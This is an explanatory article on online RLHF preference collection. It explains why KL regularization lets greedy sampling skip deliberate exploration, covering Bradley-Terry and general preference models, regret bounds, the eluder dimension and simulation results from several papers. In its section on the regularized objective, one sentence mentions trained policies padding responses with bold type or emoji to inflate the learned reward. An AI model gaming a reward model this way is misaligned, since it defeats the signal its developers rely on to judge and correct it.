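# When regularization makes deliberate exploration unnecessary in online preference collection

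## How preferences are collected in rounds, and why exploration is usually needed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about its answers. People, or an AI judge standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. A lab can gather all its comparisons before training starts, but many labs work in rounds instead. In each round, the current model generates answers, annotators compare them, and the lab updates the model, which then generates the answers for the next round. Researchers call this online, or iterative, preference collection.

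Collecting preferences in rounds usually produces a better model than training on a fixed set of comparisons. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried both with an 8-billion-parameter model and scored the results on AlpacaEval-2, a benchmark on which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. The starting model had a win rate of 10.2%. Training on a fixed set raised it to 22.5%, and three rounds of collection raised it to 31.3%. One reason rounds help is that the model drifts away from its starting point during training. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic run in which the trained model gave its responses, on average, more than exp(25) times the probability that the starting model gave them, a factor of about 72 billion. Comparisons among the starting model's answers carry little information about answers it was so much less likely to give. The drawback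 is that every round needs new responses and new labels, which is why *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes an offline substitute.

A loop that generates its own data has a weakness, because nobody labels an answer that the model never gives. In the theory of sequential decisions, the standard remedy is deliberate exploration, which means trying some answers because their quality is uncertain. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a loop can learn efficiently without deliberate exploration when training also penalizes departures from the starting model. This was surprising because, in the ordinary case, skipping exploration fails badly.

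### One round, step by step

In this literature, a language model is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The *reference policy* is the fixed starting model, usually the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning.

1. The lab draws a prompt from its pool.
2. The current policy generates two responses. In some schemes, including the one Wu and colleagues analyze, the reference policy generates one of the pair.
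3. An annotator or an AI judge marks the better response.
4. The lab refits a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, to all the comparisons gathered so far.
5. The lab updates the policy to favour high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

Theorists tend to run these steps once per prompt. Practitioners run them in large batches: Dong and colleagues used 20,000 prompts per round for three rounds, with a reward model standing in for the human labelers. They also merged steps 4 and 5 by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons directly and leaves the reward model implicit. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe a production version at Meta, where 15 successive chat models for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger came out of such a cycle. Annotators ranked pairs of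 responses, the team trained reward models on the rankings, and reinforcement learning with a penalty followed. (Meta's reference policy was a moving average of checkpoints, whereas most of the theory assumes a fixed one.)

Setting aside the engineering details, this is a *contextual bandit* problem. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the outcome of the option it chose. "Contextual" means that the learner receives some information before each choice. Here the context is the prompt and the options are the possible responses. Prompts are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so the response in one round doesn't affect the next prompt.

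### Two models of a preference

Fitting anything to comparisons takes an assumption about how labels arise. The usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each response a hidden reward r(x, a), for prompt x and response a, and sets the chance that a beats b to

σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The lab picks the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. Only differences in reward matter, so adding a constant to every response's reward for a prompt doesn't change the label probabilities. The labels are also noisy. Theory papers commonly scale rewards between 0 and 1, and on that scale a response with reward 1 beats one with reward 0 only 73% of the time. A response that is better by 0.1 wins 52.5% of the time, so a single comparison between two close responses gives little information about which is better.

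Bradley-Terry also requires preferences to be transitive, but a population's preferences may not be. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The *general preference model* drops the reward and works directly with the win probability P(x, a, b), requiring only that P(x, a, b) and P(x, b, a) sum to 1. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, argue for it partly because fitted Bradley-Terry models predict human labels with only about 70% accuracy. That is weak evidence by itself, since noisy labels would limit accuracy under any model. They provide better evidence by comparing two models trained from the same base model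 on the same data. On the reasoning part of a reward-model benchmark, the pairwise preference model reached 94.8% and the Bradley-Terry model 87.8%. The two were close on the other parts.

### The regularized objective and its solution

The penalty in step 5 uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy π, of log(π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. The *KL-regularized objective* is

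J(π) = average reward under π − (1/η) × average KL divergence of π from π_ref.

A smaller η means stronger regularization. The penalty's weight is 1/η here, but Dong and colleagues write it as η, and papers on DPO usually write it as β. The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only near the data it was trained on. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) mentions policies that fill their responses with bold type or emoji to raise the learned reward.

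For any reward function r, exactly one policy maximizes this objective:

π_r(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) × exp(η r(x, a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, so that the probabilities add to 1. The proof takes two lines. Solve the formula for r and substitute the result into J. For a single prompt this leaves J(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_r), and since a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two policies coincide, π_r is the unique maximum. The same identity prices every mistake: a policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly its KL divergence from the optimal policy, divided by η.

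Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 0.2 and 0.8, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of only 0.17 when η = 1, but 0.98 when η = 10. The worse response keeps a nonzero probability in both cases. For a real language model, nobody can compute Z because it sums over every possible text, so step 5 only approximates π_r.

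The general preference model has no reward to put in the exponent, and the objective becomes a game between two policies. Each policy's payoff is its probability of beating the other, minus a KL penalty for departing from the reference policy. Ye and colleagues show that the game has a single equilibrium, at which both players use the same policy. This policy has the same form as before, except that the probability of beating the equilibrium policy replaces the reward, so the policy appears on both sides of its equation.

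### Regret, and what "greedy" means

*Regret* measures a collection strategy by its accumulated losses. In an ordinary bandit, it is the sum over T rounds of the best option's average payoff minus the chosen option's average payoff. Regret that grows in proportion to T means the learner keeps making the same mistake. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. *Regularized regret* replaces payoff with J, so each round adds the optimal policy's J minus the current policy's J.

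*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) defines *greedy sampling* as fitting the reward model to the data so far, putting the estimate into the formula for π_r, and drawing responses from the resulting policy, with no bonus for uncertainty. This rule is randomized, unlike a greedy learner in the bandit literature, which always takes the option with the highest estimate. Zhao and colleagues also use "greedy" differently, for a policy that simply maximizes reward. In the example above, a learner that is greedy in the bandit sense never gives the worse response again, while greedy sampling at η = 1 gives it 83% of the time.

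*Passive exploration* is the variety that such randomness produces, whether it comes from the model's own sampling or from the spread of the prompts. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for loops that sample from the current policy with no mechanism to encourage novelty. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses "passive" differently, to mean learning from a fixed dataset. *Deliberate exploration* picks prompts or responses because their value is uncertain.

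### How a greedy learner locks in

Suppose an ordinary bandit with no penalty has two options. Option A is known to give a reward of 0.5. Option B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 0.1 higher, but the learner does not know this. The learner tries B once, then always chooses the option with the higher average reward so far.

The first trial of B fails with probability 0.4. B's average is then 0 against A's 0.5, so the learner takes A. Taking A produces no data about B, so B's average stays at 0 and the learner keeps taking A, losing 0.1 each round. This outcome adds about 0.04T to the expected loss over T rounds.

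That figure is a lower bound, because B can also succeed at first and then fail often enough to be abandoned. If ties go to B, the learner abandons it as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. B's successes minus its failures form a random walk that steps up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. This walk eventually falls below zero with probability 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. Over many rounds, the greedy learner's chance of getting stuck on the worse option therefore approaches two thirds, and its expected loss approaches 0.067T.

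The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a similar example, a choice between a certain payoff of 1/2 and a coin that pays with probability 3/4, and attributes the failure to partial feedback. If every round revealed the payoff of both options, B's average would correct itself and greedy choice would do well. More initial trials make the failure less likely but don't rule it out. After ten initial trials, B's average is still below 0.5 with probability 0.17. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) cites a general result that such failures can occur after any number n of initial samples, with a probability that shrinks no faster than 1/√n. Greedy choice can also fail when options share structure, so that data on one option gives information about others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) proves that in some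 structured problems a greedy learner settles permanently on a decoy option with constant probability.

### What optimism repairs, and what it costs

*Optimism* is the classical repair. The learner adds to each option's average a bonus that is large when the option has few trials, and takes the option with the highest total. In the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, as the monograph presents it, the bonus for an option with n trials is

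√(2 log(2T²K/δ) / n),

where K is the number of options and δ is the tolerated chance that some estimate misses by more than its bonus.

With T at one million rounds and δ at 0.05, B has an average of 0 and a bonus of 8 after one failed trial, so the learner tries it again. The bonus shrinks as trials accumulate, but with probability at least 95%, B's average plus bonus never falls below its true success rate of 0.6, and the learner never abandons B for A. If B's true success rate were instead 0.4, the bonus would lead the learner to try B roughly 6,400 times before ruling it out, for a total loss of about 640. By comparison, the greedy learner's expected loss in the original problem is at least 40,000.

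The hardest problems for any learner have small gaps. Ruling out an option that is worse by g takes on the order of 1/g² trials, each adding g to the loss, for a total near 1/g. The loss also cannot exceed gT, the total from choosing the worse option every time. These two limits are equal when g is about 1/√T, which gives a loss of about √T. The monograph shows that, for K options, UCB keeps regret to order √(KT), up to a logarithmic factor, and that every algorithm has regret of order √(KT) on some problem. Square-root growth is thus the classical worst-case benchmark, and papers on regularized loops compare their results with it.

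These methods do not carry over easily to language models. The UCB bonus depends on a count of trials, and a response several hundred words long almost never occurs twice. The learner must instead estimate how well the existing comparisons determine the reward of an unlabeled response. Dong and colleagues note that this uncertainty has a formula only when reward is linear in known features, and Wu and colleagues call the necessary confidence bounds computationally infeasible outside simple settings. Approximations add complexity. For example, the pipeline in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) includes an extra network for estimating uncertainty, which needs an update after every batch of labels. A bonus can also misdirect exploration. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that many published bonuses come from averages over the current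 policy's responses, although training relies mostly on older comparisons that cover the possibilities unevenly.

An exploration bonus also spends part of the annotation budget on responses that the reward model rates as worse, because it changes the loop's behaviour only when it promotes a response over one with a higher estimated reward. Many teams use simpler sources of variety instead. Dong and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt, four at each of two sampling temperatures (settings for how random the output is), and paired the response their reward model ranked best with the one it ranked worst. This widens the contrast within each pair but does not involve estimating the reward model's uncertainty.

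## Decide what the collected preferences must achieve

Whether a loop can skip deliberate exploration depends on what the lab wants from the comparisons, because a loop can meet one goal perfectly and do badly on another. The lab may want a policy close to the regularized optimum, which is the policy that maximizes J under the true reward. It may want as much reward as possible, without counting the penalty. Or it may only want a reward model that ranks the best response to each prompt first.

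The table shows how greedy sampling performs in three situations on the earlier prompt, which has two responses with rewards of 0.2 and 0.8. The reference policy gives the better response a probability of 0.1. In the last row, the learner's estimated difference in rewards is 0.4, but the true difference is 0.6.

| Situation | Shortfall in J | Shortfall in plain reward | Loss from picking the top-ranked response |
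|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards known exactly, η = 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rewards known exactly, η = 10 | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Difference underestimated, η = 10 | 0.015 | 0.085 | 0 |

The learner in the first row has nothing left to learn, yet it gives up half a point of reward in every round.

### Matching the regularized optimum

Most of the favorable results for greedy sampling concern this target. Wu and colleagues, for example, prove that regularized regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. One argument for this target is that labs train with the penalty. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier theory for considering only reward maximization and so departing from practice. A lab that would be content to deploy the maximizer of J should use this target.

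The choice of target affects how fast learning appears to be, and some of the speed in recent results comes from scoring algorithms on the regularized objective instead of plain reward. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that algorithms trained with a KL penalty but scored on plain reward still need on the order of 1/ε² samples to get within ε of the best policy. When scored on the regularized objective, they need only on the order of 1/ε.

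The standard can also be mixed. According to *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026), developers in many practical settings want to compete with the regularized optimum but care only about the unpenalized cost. Greedy sampling does reasonably well by this standard, though the logarithmic rate doesn't carry over automatically. If the current policy falls short of the optimal J by g, its KL divergence from the optimal policy is ηg. Pinsker's inequality, which limits how differently two policies can behave given their KL divergence, then implies that their average rewards differ by at most √(ηg/2), for rewards between 0 and 1. At η = 10, a shortfall in J of 0.001 still allows a difference in reward of 0.07. Over T rounds, the differences add up to at most √(ηTG/2), where G is the regularized regret. If G is logarithmic, this bound grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per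 round still goes to zero.

### Earning the most reward

Strong regularization keeps the policy near the reference, and Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with logarithmic regularized regret might therefore not achieve optimal ordinary regret. The first row of the table shows an extreme case, in which the learner has zero regularized regret over 10,000 rounds but an ordinary regret of about 4,990.

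How much reward the regularized optimum gives up depends on how often the reference policy produces good responses. Suppose that, for some prompt, it produces responses of quality at least q with total probability p. Now imagine a policy that keeps sampling from the reference until it gets one of these. This policy earns at least q on average. It multiplies the probability of every acceptable response by 1/p, so its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/p), and its J is at least q − log(1/p)/η. The regularized optimum has a J at least as high. Since the penalty is never negative, its average reward is at least as high as its J. The regularized optimum therefore earns at least

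q − log(1/p)/η.

With p = 0.01 and η = 10, the guarantee allows a loss of 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest possible loss is 0.26. It occurs when all responses other than the good ones are worse than q by 0.36, and the optimal policy gives a good response only 28% of the time. If the good responses are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, the loss is under 0.005, because the exponential weighting almost eliminates the bad ones.

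For a response of probability e^(−50), the guarantee at η = 10 is q − 5, which is vacuous when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The actual loss can also be nearly total, because the optimal policy raises the probability of any response by a factor of at most e^10, so this one would appear about once in 10^17 samples. Probabilities this small are ordinary for text. For example, a particular 100-token response has a probability of about e^(−51) if the model gives each token a probability of 0.6. But p is the total probability of all responses that are at least as good, so it can be far larger when a good answer has many possible wordings.

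An exploration bonus does not necessarily help. The algorithm that Ji and colleagues analyze adds a bonus to each reward estimate, caps the sum at 1, and puts it into the usual formula for the regularized policy. With this cap, even the most optimistic estimate cannot raise a response's probability by more than a factor of e^η. The algorithm also targets the same regularized optimum as greedy sampling. A lab that wants higher reward, not counting the penalty, has to weaken the penalty or start from a better reference policy, and with a weak penalty, the classical need for exploration returns.

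In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) examine whether a suitable η could give greedy sampling a good guarantee on both measures. They work with general preferences, where regret measures how far a policy falls below an even score against its strongest opponent. They show that ordinary regret is at most regularized regret plus TD/η, where D is the largest KL divergence between any policy and the reference. For the second term to grow more slowly than T, η must increase with T. But the known bound on greedy sampling's regularized regret contains a factor of e^η. At T = 10,000, setting η = 100 reduces the second term to 100D but raises e^η to about 10^43. Lee and colleagues prove that no choice of η makes the combined bound grow as T raised to a power below 1. This result applies only to the existing bound, and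 greedy sampling may do better.

They get a better guarantee by changing how the loop collects data. One response in each pair still comes from the greedy policy, and the other comes from a fixed policy whose responses vary in every direction of the feature space. Regularized regret is then at most of order √T, up to logarithms, for any η. Setting η near √T keeps ordinary regret to the same order if D is finite. This method still doesn't use uncertainty estimates to vary the responses, but it requires someone to supply a fixed policy with that variety.

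### Learning which response is best

Annotators can compare bad drafts without harming any user, so a lab that pays for labels may not care how much reward it earns during collection, though a lab that gathers preferences from live traffic should. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the distinction with two trials. In a trial for a severe disease, every wrong treatment harms a patient. A cosmetics company tests its creams before it sells any, so only the quality of the product it finally picks matters. Bubeck and colleagues use *simple regret* to mean how far that final choice falls short of the best option.

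The two aims conflict. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the smaller a strategy's guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger its simple regret must be once the number of trials is large. A UCB learner tries inferior options only a logarithmic number of times, which leaves it little evidence for ruling them out. Simply trying all K options equally often does better in the long run. After n trials, its expected simple regret is at most the sum, over the inferior options, of

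Δ exp(−Δ² n/K),

where Δ is the option's gap to the best. For two options with a gap of 0.1, 2,000 trials reduce this to about 0.000005.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) applies a criterion of this kind, *temperature-zero regret*, to greedy preference collection. It is the true reward of the best response minus the true reward of the response that the fitted reward model ranks first, averaged over prompts. The name is a little misleading, because running a language model at temperature zero returns the response that the policy builds from its most probable tokens, which need not be the one with the highest reward. In the table's first row, the reward model ranks the better response first, but the policy still gives the worse one most of the time. The criterion therefore suits a lab that will use the reward model itself to pick among candidate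 responses, but it doesn't show whether the trained policy will give good ones.

Kang assumes that the true reward function belongs to the class the lab is fitting and that the lab finds the exact best fit. The theorems need two further conditions:

- **Compactness.** For any tolerance, a finite number of reward functions approximate the whole class, and each function is continuous in the response. Linear and neural reward models with bounded parameters qualify under mild conditions.
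- **A uniform best-response margin.** Under every reward function in the class, the best response to almost every prompt beats all others that the reference policy can produce by at least a fixed amount.

Under these conditions, the total temperature-zero regret of greedy online collection stays below a constant, however long the loop runs, when both responses come from the current policy. Kang's other main result is that with a fixed log of comparisons between reference responses, the expected error falls exponentially with the size of the log. Getting the error below ε therefore takes on the order of log(1/ε) comparisons.

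The proof first uses the margin to show that two reward functions must agree on the best response if they differ by less than half the margin on every response. Compactness then implies that the class contains only finitely many rules for choosing a best response, so any wrong rule performs worse than the correct one by at least some fixed amount. A reward function with a wrong rule also fits the reference comparisons worse, on average, by at least some fixed amount γ. It can fit best only if label noise outweighs that difference, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate. In the online case, a convergent geometric series bounds the error probabilities, so their sum is finite.

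### How much the margin assumes

The margin condition is much stronger than it looks, because it must hold for every reward function in the class. If the class contains all linear rewards with weights in some bounded range, any one of them can be turned into any other in small steps, and no step smaller than half the margin can change the best response. So all of them must agree on the best response to almost every prompt, and the lab has nothing to learn. The same is true of a neural reward model whose parameters vary continuously. The condition can leave the lab something to learn only if the class has gaps, as a finite list of candidates does. Kang's extension to general preferences assumes a finite list and needs no margin.

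The results probably hold under the weaker condition that only the true reward function has a margin. By compactness, any candidate at least half a margin away from it still fits worse by some fixed amount. The fitted function is therefore close enough to the true one to rank the best response first, except with exponentially small probability.

Even this condition is hard to believe for open-ended text, because a copy of the best answer with one comma moved would have to be worse by the full margin. Kang argues that the margin restricts attention to differences large enough for users to notice, but the condition forbids smaller differences rather than ignoring them. Near-ties do little damage, since the runner-up is almost as good as the best answer, but they remove the exponential rate. Bubeck and colleagues show that with no minimum gap, every strategy has a simple regret of at least √(K/n)/20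 on some problem.

For rewards within 0.5 of zero and γ = 0.01, the constants make Kang's bound for a fixed log uninformative until the log holds more than 2.5 million comparisons.

Learning was much faster than that in Kang's simulation, which used a linear test problem from Wu and colleagues with six possible responses and η set to 1, 2 or 3. In 50 runs at each setting, temperature-zero regret fell almost to zero well before round 100, and the running total levelled off. With fixed logs, an exponential curve fitted the decline better than one proportional to 1/n (R² of 0.875 against 0.656).

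But this was an easy problem. Kang searched for one in which the best response led by at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts, and accepted the 47th candidate. The average lead was 1.9, enough to win 87% of comparisons. The same response is almost certainly best for every prompt, because rewards vary continuously with the prompt, and if the best response changed, some of the 20,000 prompts would have been close to a tie. The fitted exponential curve was already near 0.0001 at 100 comparisons, so the comparison between the two curves concerns only a small remaining error. Kang also acknowledges that the fitted class violates the margin condition, since it includes a reward function that ties all six responses. The simulation included no exploring method, so we can't tell from it whether exploration would have been faster.

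For a lab deciding how to collect data, the result for fixed logs is more informative. If comparisons between reference responses are enough to identify the best response exponentially fast, then under these assumptions the lab needs neither an exploration bonus nor an online loop. Kang's proof gives a weaker guarantee for the loop than for fixed logs, because it uses only the fact that the current policy stays within a bounded likelihood ratio of the reference. For pairs of responses, this divides the guaranteed exponential rate by e^(8ηB), where B is the largest reward in absolute value. With B = 0.5, that is a factor of 55 at η = 1 and about 10^17 at η = 10.

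Adapting the collection to earlier results can still save labels. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes Successive Rejects, which drops the worst-looking option after each phase. Suppose that, of 100 options, the second best is 0.1 worse than the best and the other 98 are 0.5 worse. Apart from a numerical constant, the error of Successive Rejects after n labels falls like exp(−n/2,270), while the bound for equal sampling falls like exp(−n/10,000).

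A loop can also reduce the number of labels needed in a similar way when good responses are rare. A response with a reference probability of 0.01 appears in only about 2% of the pairs in a fixed log. Once the reward model starts to score it highly, greedy sampling produces it more often, and the lab collects more comparisons that include it. Kang's bound does not account for this effect, which may partly explain why Dong and colleagues got much better results with three rounds than with a fixed set.

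## Run the loop without an exploration bonus

The greedy algorithm that Wu and colleagues analyze is close to what many labs already run. It takes as input the reference policy, a class of candidate reward functions, and η. The current policy starts as the reference policy, and each round goes as follows.

1. Draw a prompt x.
2. Draw one response from the current policy and, independently, one from the reference policy.
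3. Ask the annotator which response is better and add the answer to the data.
4. Find the candidate reward function r̂ that makes all the labels gathered so far most probable under the Bradley-Terry model.
5. Replace the current policy with the exact regularized optimum for r̂, which is π(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) × exp(η r̂(x, a)) / Z(x).

Under general preferences, step 4 fits win probabilities instead of rewards, and step 5 takes the equilibrium policy of the fitted game. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues find that policy by applying its formula repeatedly until the policy stops changing.

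Earlier algorithms with guarantees add optimism to one of these steps. Some add an uncertainty bonus to r̂ in step 5. Others change step 2, taking the second response from a policy designed to be as uncertain as possible relative to the first. Both approaches require calculating the learner's uncertainty about responses it might give. The greedy algorithm skips that calculation and uses r̂ as fitted.

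The loop can run without an exploration bonus because KL regularization keeps the policy sampling every response, so estimation errors become small. The regularization also ensures that small errors do very little harm.

### Errors cost only their square

A policy's shortfall in J is its KL divergence from the optimal policy, divided by η. For example, a prompt might have two responses that the reference policy gives equally often. One is better by 0.1, but the learner estimates that they are equally good. At η = 1, the learner gives each response a probability of 0.5, while the optimal policy gives the better one 0.525. The KL divergence between these policies, and so the loss in J, is 0.00125. If the learner had missed a difference of 0.05 instead, the loss would have been 0.00031, a quarter as much.

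An unregularized learner that picks the wrong response because of the same mistake loses the full 0.1, and halving the error only halves the loss. This is because expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so its maximum is at a corner, where one response has all the probability. A small misjudgement can send the learner to a different corner. The KL penalty curves the objective and moves the maximum into the interior, where the slope is zero, so a small step away from the maximum lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the step.

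The general formula comes from moving in a straight line from the true reward to the estimate. Let Δ(a) be the error in the estimated reward of response a, and let π_s be the optimal policy for the reward a fraction s of the way along the line. Differentiating J(π_s) with respect to s and adding up the changes gives

shortfall in J = η × ∫₀¹ s Var_s(Δ) ds,

where Var_s(Δ) is the variance of the error over responses drawn from π_s. Wang and colleagues reach the same variance with the mean value theorem. Since a variance ignores constants, an error that is the same for every response costs nothing. That suits preference data, which reveal only differences in reward.

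If the errors for a prompt all lie within a range of width w, their variance is at most w²/4, and the shortfall is at most ηw²/8. With η = 1 and w = 0.1, this bound is 0.00125, so the two-response example is essentially the worst case for errors of that size. The shortfall also never exceeds w, so the squared bound is tighter only when w is below 8/η. At η = 1 that includes every possible error, but at η = 100 it requires w to be below 0.08.

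Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√t after t comparisons, and their squares like 1/t. Summed over T rounds, 1/√t grows like √T and 1/t grows like log T. For 10,000 rounds, the sums are about 199 and 9.8. The logarithmic rate comes from summing the squared errors. It isn't specific to greedy sampling, since *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* had already proved such a rate for an algorithm with a bonus.

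### No response is abandoned

Having regret depend on squared errors helps only if the errors shrink, including errors on responses the learner currently underrates and that an unregularized greedy learner would stop trying.

Greedy sampling never stops trying them completely. In the formula for π, the factor exp(η r̂) lies between 1 and e^η when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Z is an average of these factors over the reference policy, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives the bound on the likelihood ratio that Wu and colleagues build on:

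e^(−η) ≤ π(a | x) / π_ref(a | x) ≤ e^η.

This holds for every policy the algorithm could adopt, however wrong the fitted reward is, so the probabilities that any two such policies assign to the same response differ by a factor of at most e^(2η). The argument only works if step 5 starts from the original reference policy every time. If each round's policy became the reference for the next, the factors would multiply across rounds.

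The earlier two-option example shows how much protection this gives. Option A has a reward of 0.5. Option B has a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, but it has just failed on its only trial. If the reference policy assigns both options probability 0.5, greedy sampling now chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e^(η/2)).

| η | Probability of B after the failure | Average wait for the next trial of B | Expected loss in J during the wait |
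|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 2.6 rounds | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.076 | 13 rounds | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.0067 | 149 rounds | 19 |
| 20 | 0.000045 | 22,000 rounds | 2,300 |

At η = 1 the learner soon tries B again after the failed trial, B's average drifts towards 0.6, and the policy settles near the optimal probability of 0.525. At η = 20 the learner will also return to B eventually, but probably not within 10,000 rounds. When it does, the trial fails with probability 0.4, and then the wait starts again.

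### What the theorems guarantee

To turn this into a bound on regret, Wu and colleagues use a measure of how long a class of reward functions can keep surprising a learner. Take two candidate reward functions, and let D_i be the amount by which they disagree about the difference in reward between the two responses in round i. The uncertainty of the pair in round t is

U_t = the largest value, over all pairs of candidates, of |D_t| / √(λ + D₁² + … + D_(t−1)²),

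where λ is a positive constant. U_t is large when two candidates have agreed about all the earlier pairs, so that the data cannot tell them apart, but disagree about the new one. The *eluder dimension*, d, is the largest total of min(1, U_t²) that any sequence of T prompts and pairs could produce. For general preferences the definition is the same, with D_i as the disagreement about a win probability.

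As a simple case, suppose the learner observes rewards directly, λ = 1, and there are 100 unrelated options, each with a reward between 0 and 1. An option the learner has tried n times adds at most 1/(1 + n) to the total, so over 10,000 rounds the total cannot exceed about 519. Structure can make d much smaller. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* that d grows only like log T when rewards are linear in a fixed set of features. But d can also be very large. Suppose there are a million possible responses, and each candidate function gives a reward of 1 to a single response and 0 to all the others. The reward of an untried response can then remain uncertain however many others the learner has tried, so d is as large as the number of rounds until the responses run out.

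The theorems assume that the class contains a finite number N of candidates, that the truth is one of them, and that the learner finds the exact best fit. (Standard arguments extend the results to infinite classes.) With probability at least 1 − δ, regularized regret over T rounds is then at most of order

e^η × d × log(NT/δ)

for both preference models. This statement abbreviates how the bound depends on η. The proofs in Wu and colleagues end with the larger factors in the first row of the table below, which leaves out numerical constants. The second row gives the later bounds by Wang and colleagues for the same algorithm.

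| | Bradley-Terry | General preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Original analysis | η e^(2η) × d × log(NT/δ) | (η e^(3η) + η³ e^(9η)) × d × log(NT/δ) |
| Without the eluder dimension | η e^(2η) × log T × log(NT/δ) | η e^(3η) × log T × log(NT/δ) |

In the example with a million candidates, the original bounds grow faster than T, so they guarantee nothing, while the later ones grow only logarithmically. For general preferences, the dependence on η also improves, with the leading factor at η = 1 falling from about 8,100 to 20.

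### The proof without the eluder dimension

The eluder dimension describes the most surprising sequence of data possible, which greedy sampling doesn't produce. Prompts arrive at random, and every policy stays within a fixed factor of the reference, so a response that has rarely come up before is unlikely to come up now. Wang and colleagues use this fact directly in their proof for the Bradley-Terry model, which has three steps.

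1. By the argument about squared costs, the loss in round t is at most η × S_t. Here S_t is the average squared error of the current fit about the difference in reward between two responses, one from a policy π′ and one from the reference. (π′ is the optimal policy for some reward between the estimate and the truth.)
2. A best fit cannot have been badly wrong about its own training data. Take the current fit's average squared error under the sampling policies of each earlier round, and add these up. With high probability the total is at most L = 24e² log(2NT³/δ), however many rounds there have been. The policy π′ and the policy of any earlier round differ by a factor of at most e^(2η), so S_t is at most e^(2η) times the error under that round's policies. Averaging over all t − 1 earlier rounds gives S_t ≤ e^(2η) L/(t − 1).
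3. The sum of 1/(t − 1) from t = 2 to T is at most 1 + log T. Regret is therefore at most η × (4 + e^(2η) L (1 + log T)), where the 4 covers the first round.

The averaging in the second step makes an exploration bonus unnecessary. No policy can differ much from the others, so every old comparison remains relevant to the current policy, and t comparisons reduce the error by a factor of about t.

General preferences need an extra idea, since the learner's strongest opponent under the true preferences differs from the one it trained against. Wang and colleagues first show that the shortfall G is at most the distance between the learned policy and its strongest opponent, multiplied by the prediction error ε. They then show that this distance is itself at most √(2η e^η G). Together these give G ≤ √(2η e^η G) × ε, and cancelling √G from both sides leaves

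G ≤ 2η e^η ε².

The squared cost therefore remains even without a reward function. Lee and colleagues use a similar cancellation in an argument that doesn't depend on the KL penalty.

These bounds describe how regret grows, but they aren't useful for setting a labeling budget. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and η = 1, the Bradley-Terry bound falls below the trivial limit of 0.5 per round only after about 2.6 million comparisons. Real loops presumably learn much faster, because the proof assumes the worst likelihood ratio for every response in every round.

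### Greedy sampling against optimism in simulation

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on small synthetic problems. Each prompt was a random vector of five numbers, as was each of the six possible responses, and the reward was x′Wa for an unknown 5 × 5 matrix W. They set η to 1, ran each method five times and compared greedy sampling with two optimistic learners, with bonus weights of 0.3 and 0.5. The regret curves had very similar shapes. Greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the extra factor of e^η in its bound. In separate runs at η = 1, 2 and 3, greedy sampling converged each time.

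For general preferences, the optimistic method in the literature required too much computation even at this size, so Wu and colleagues instead sampled several candidates from the current policy and used the winner of a small tournament as the second response. The curves were again close, with greedy sampling slightly behind.

A bonus gained little on this easy problem. The results are only weak evidence about how far the penalty can be relaxed, although the test was somewhat harder than η = 1 suggests. As described, the construction allows rewards of up to 25, and the best and worst of the six responses to a prompt typically differ by around 2. On the theorems' scale of 0 to 1, this corresponds to an η nearer 2.

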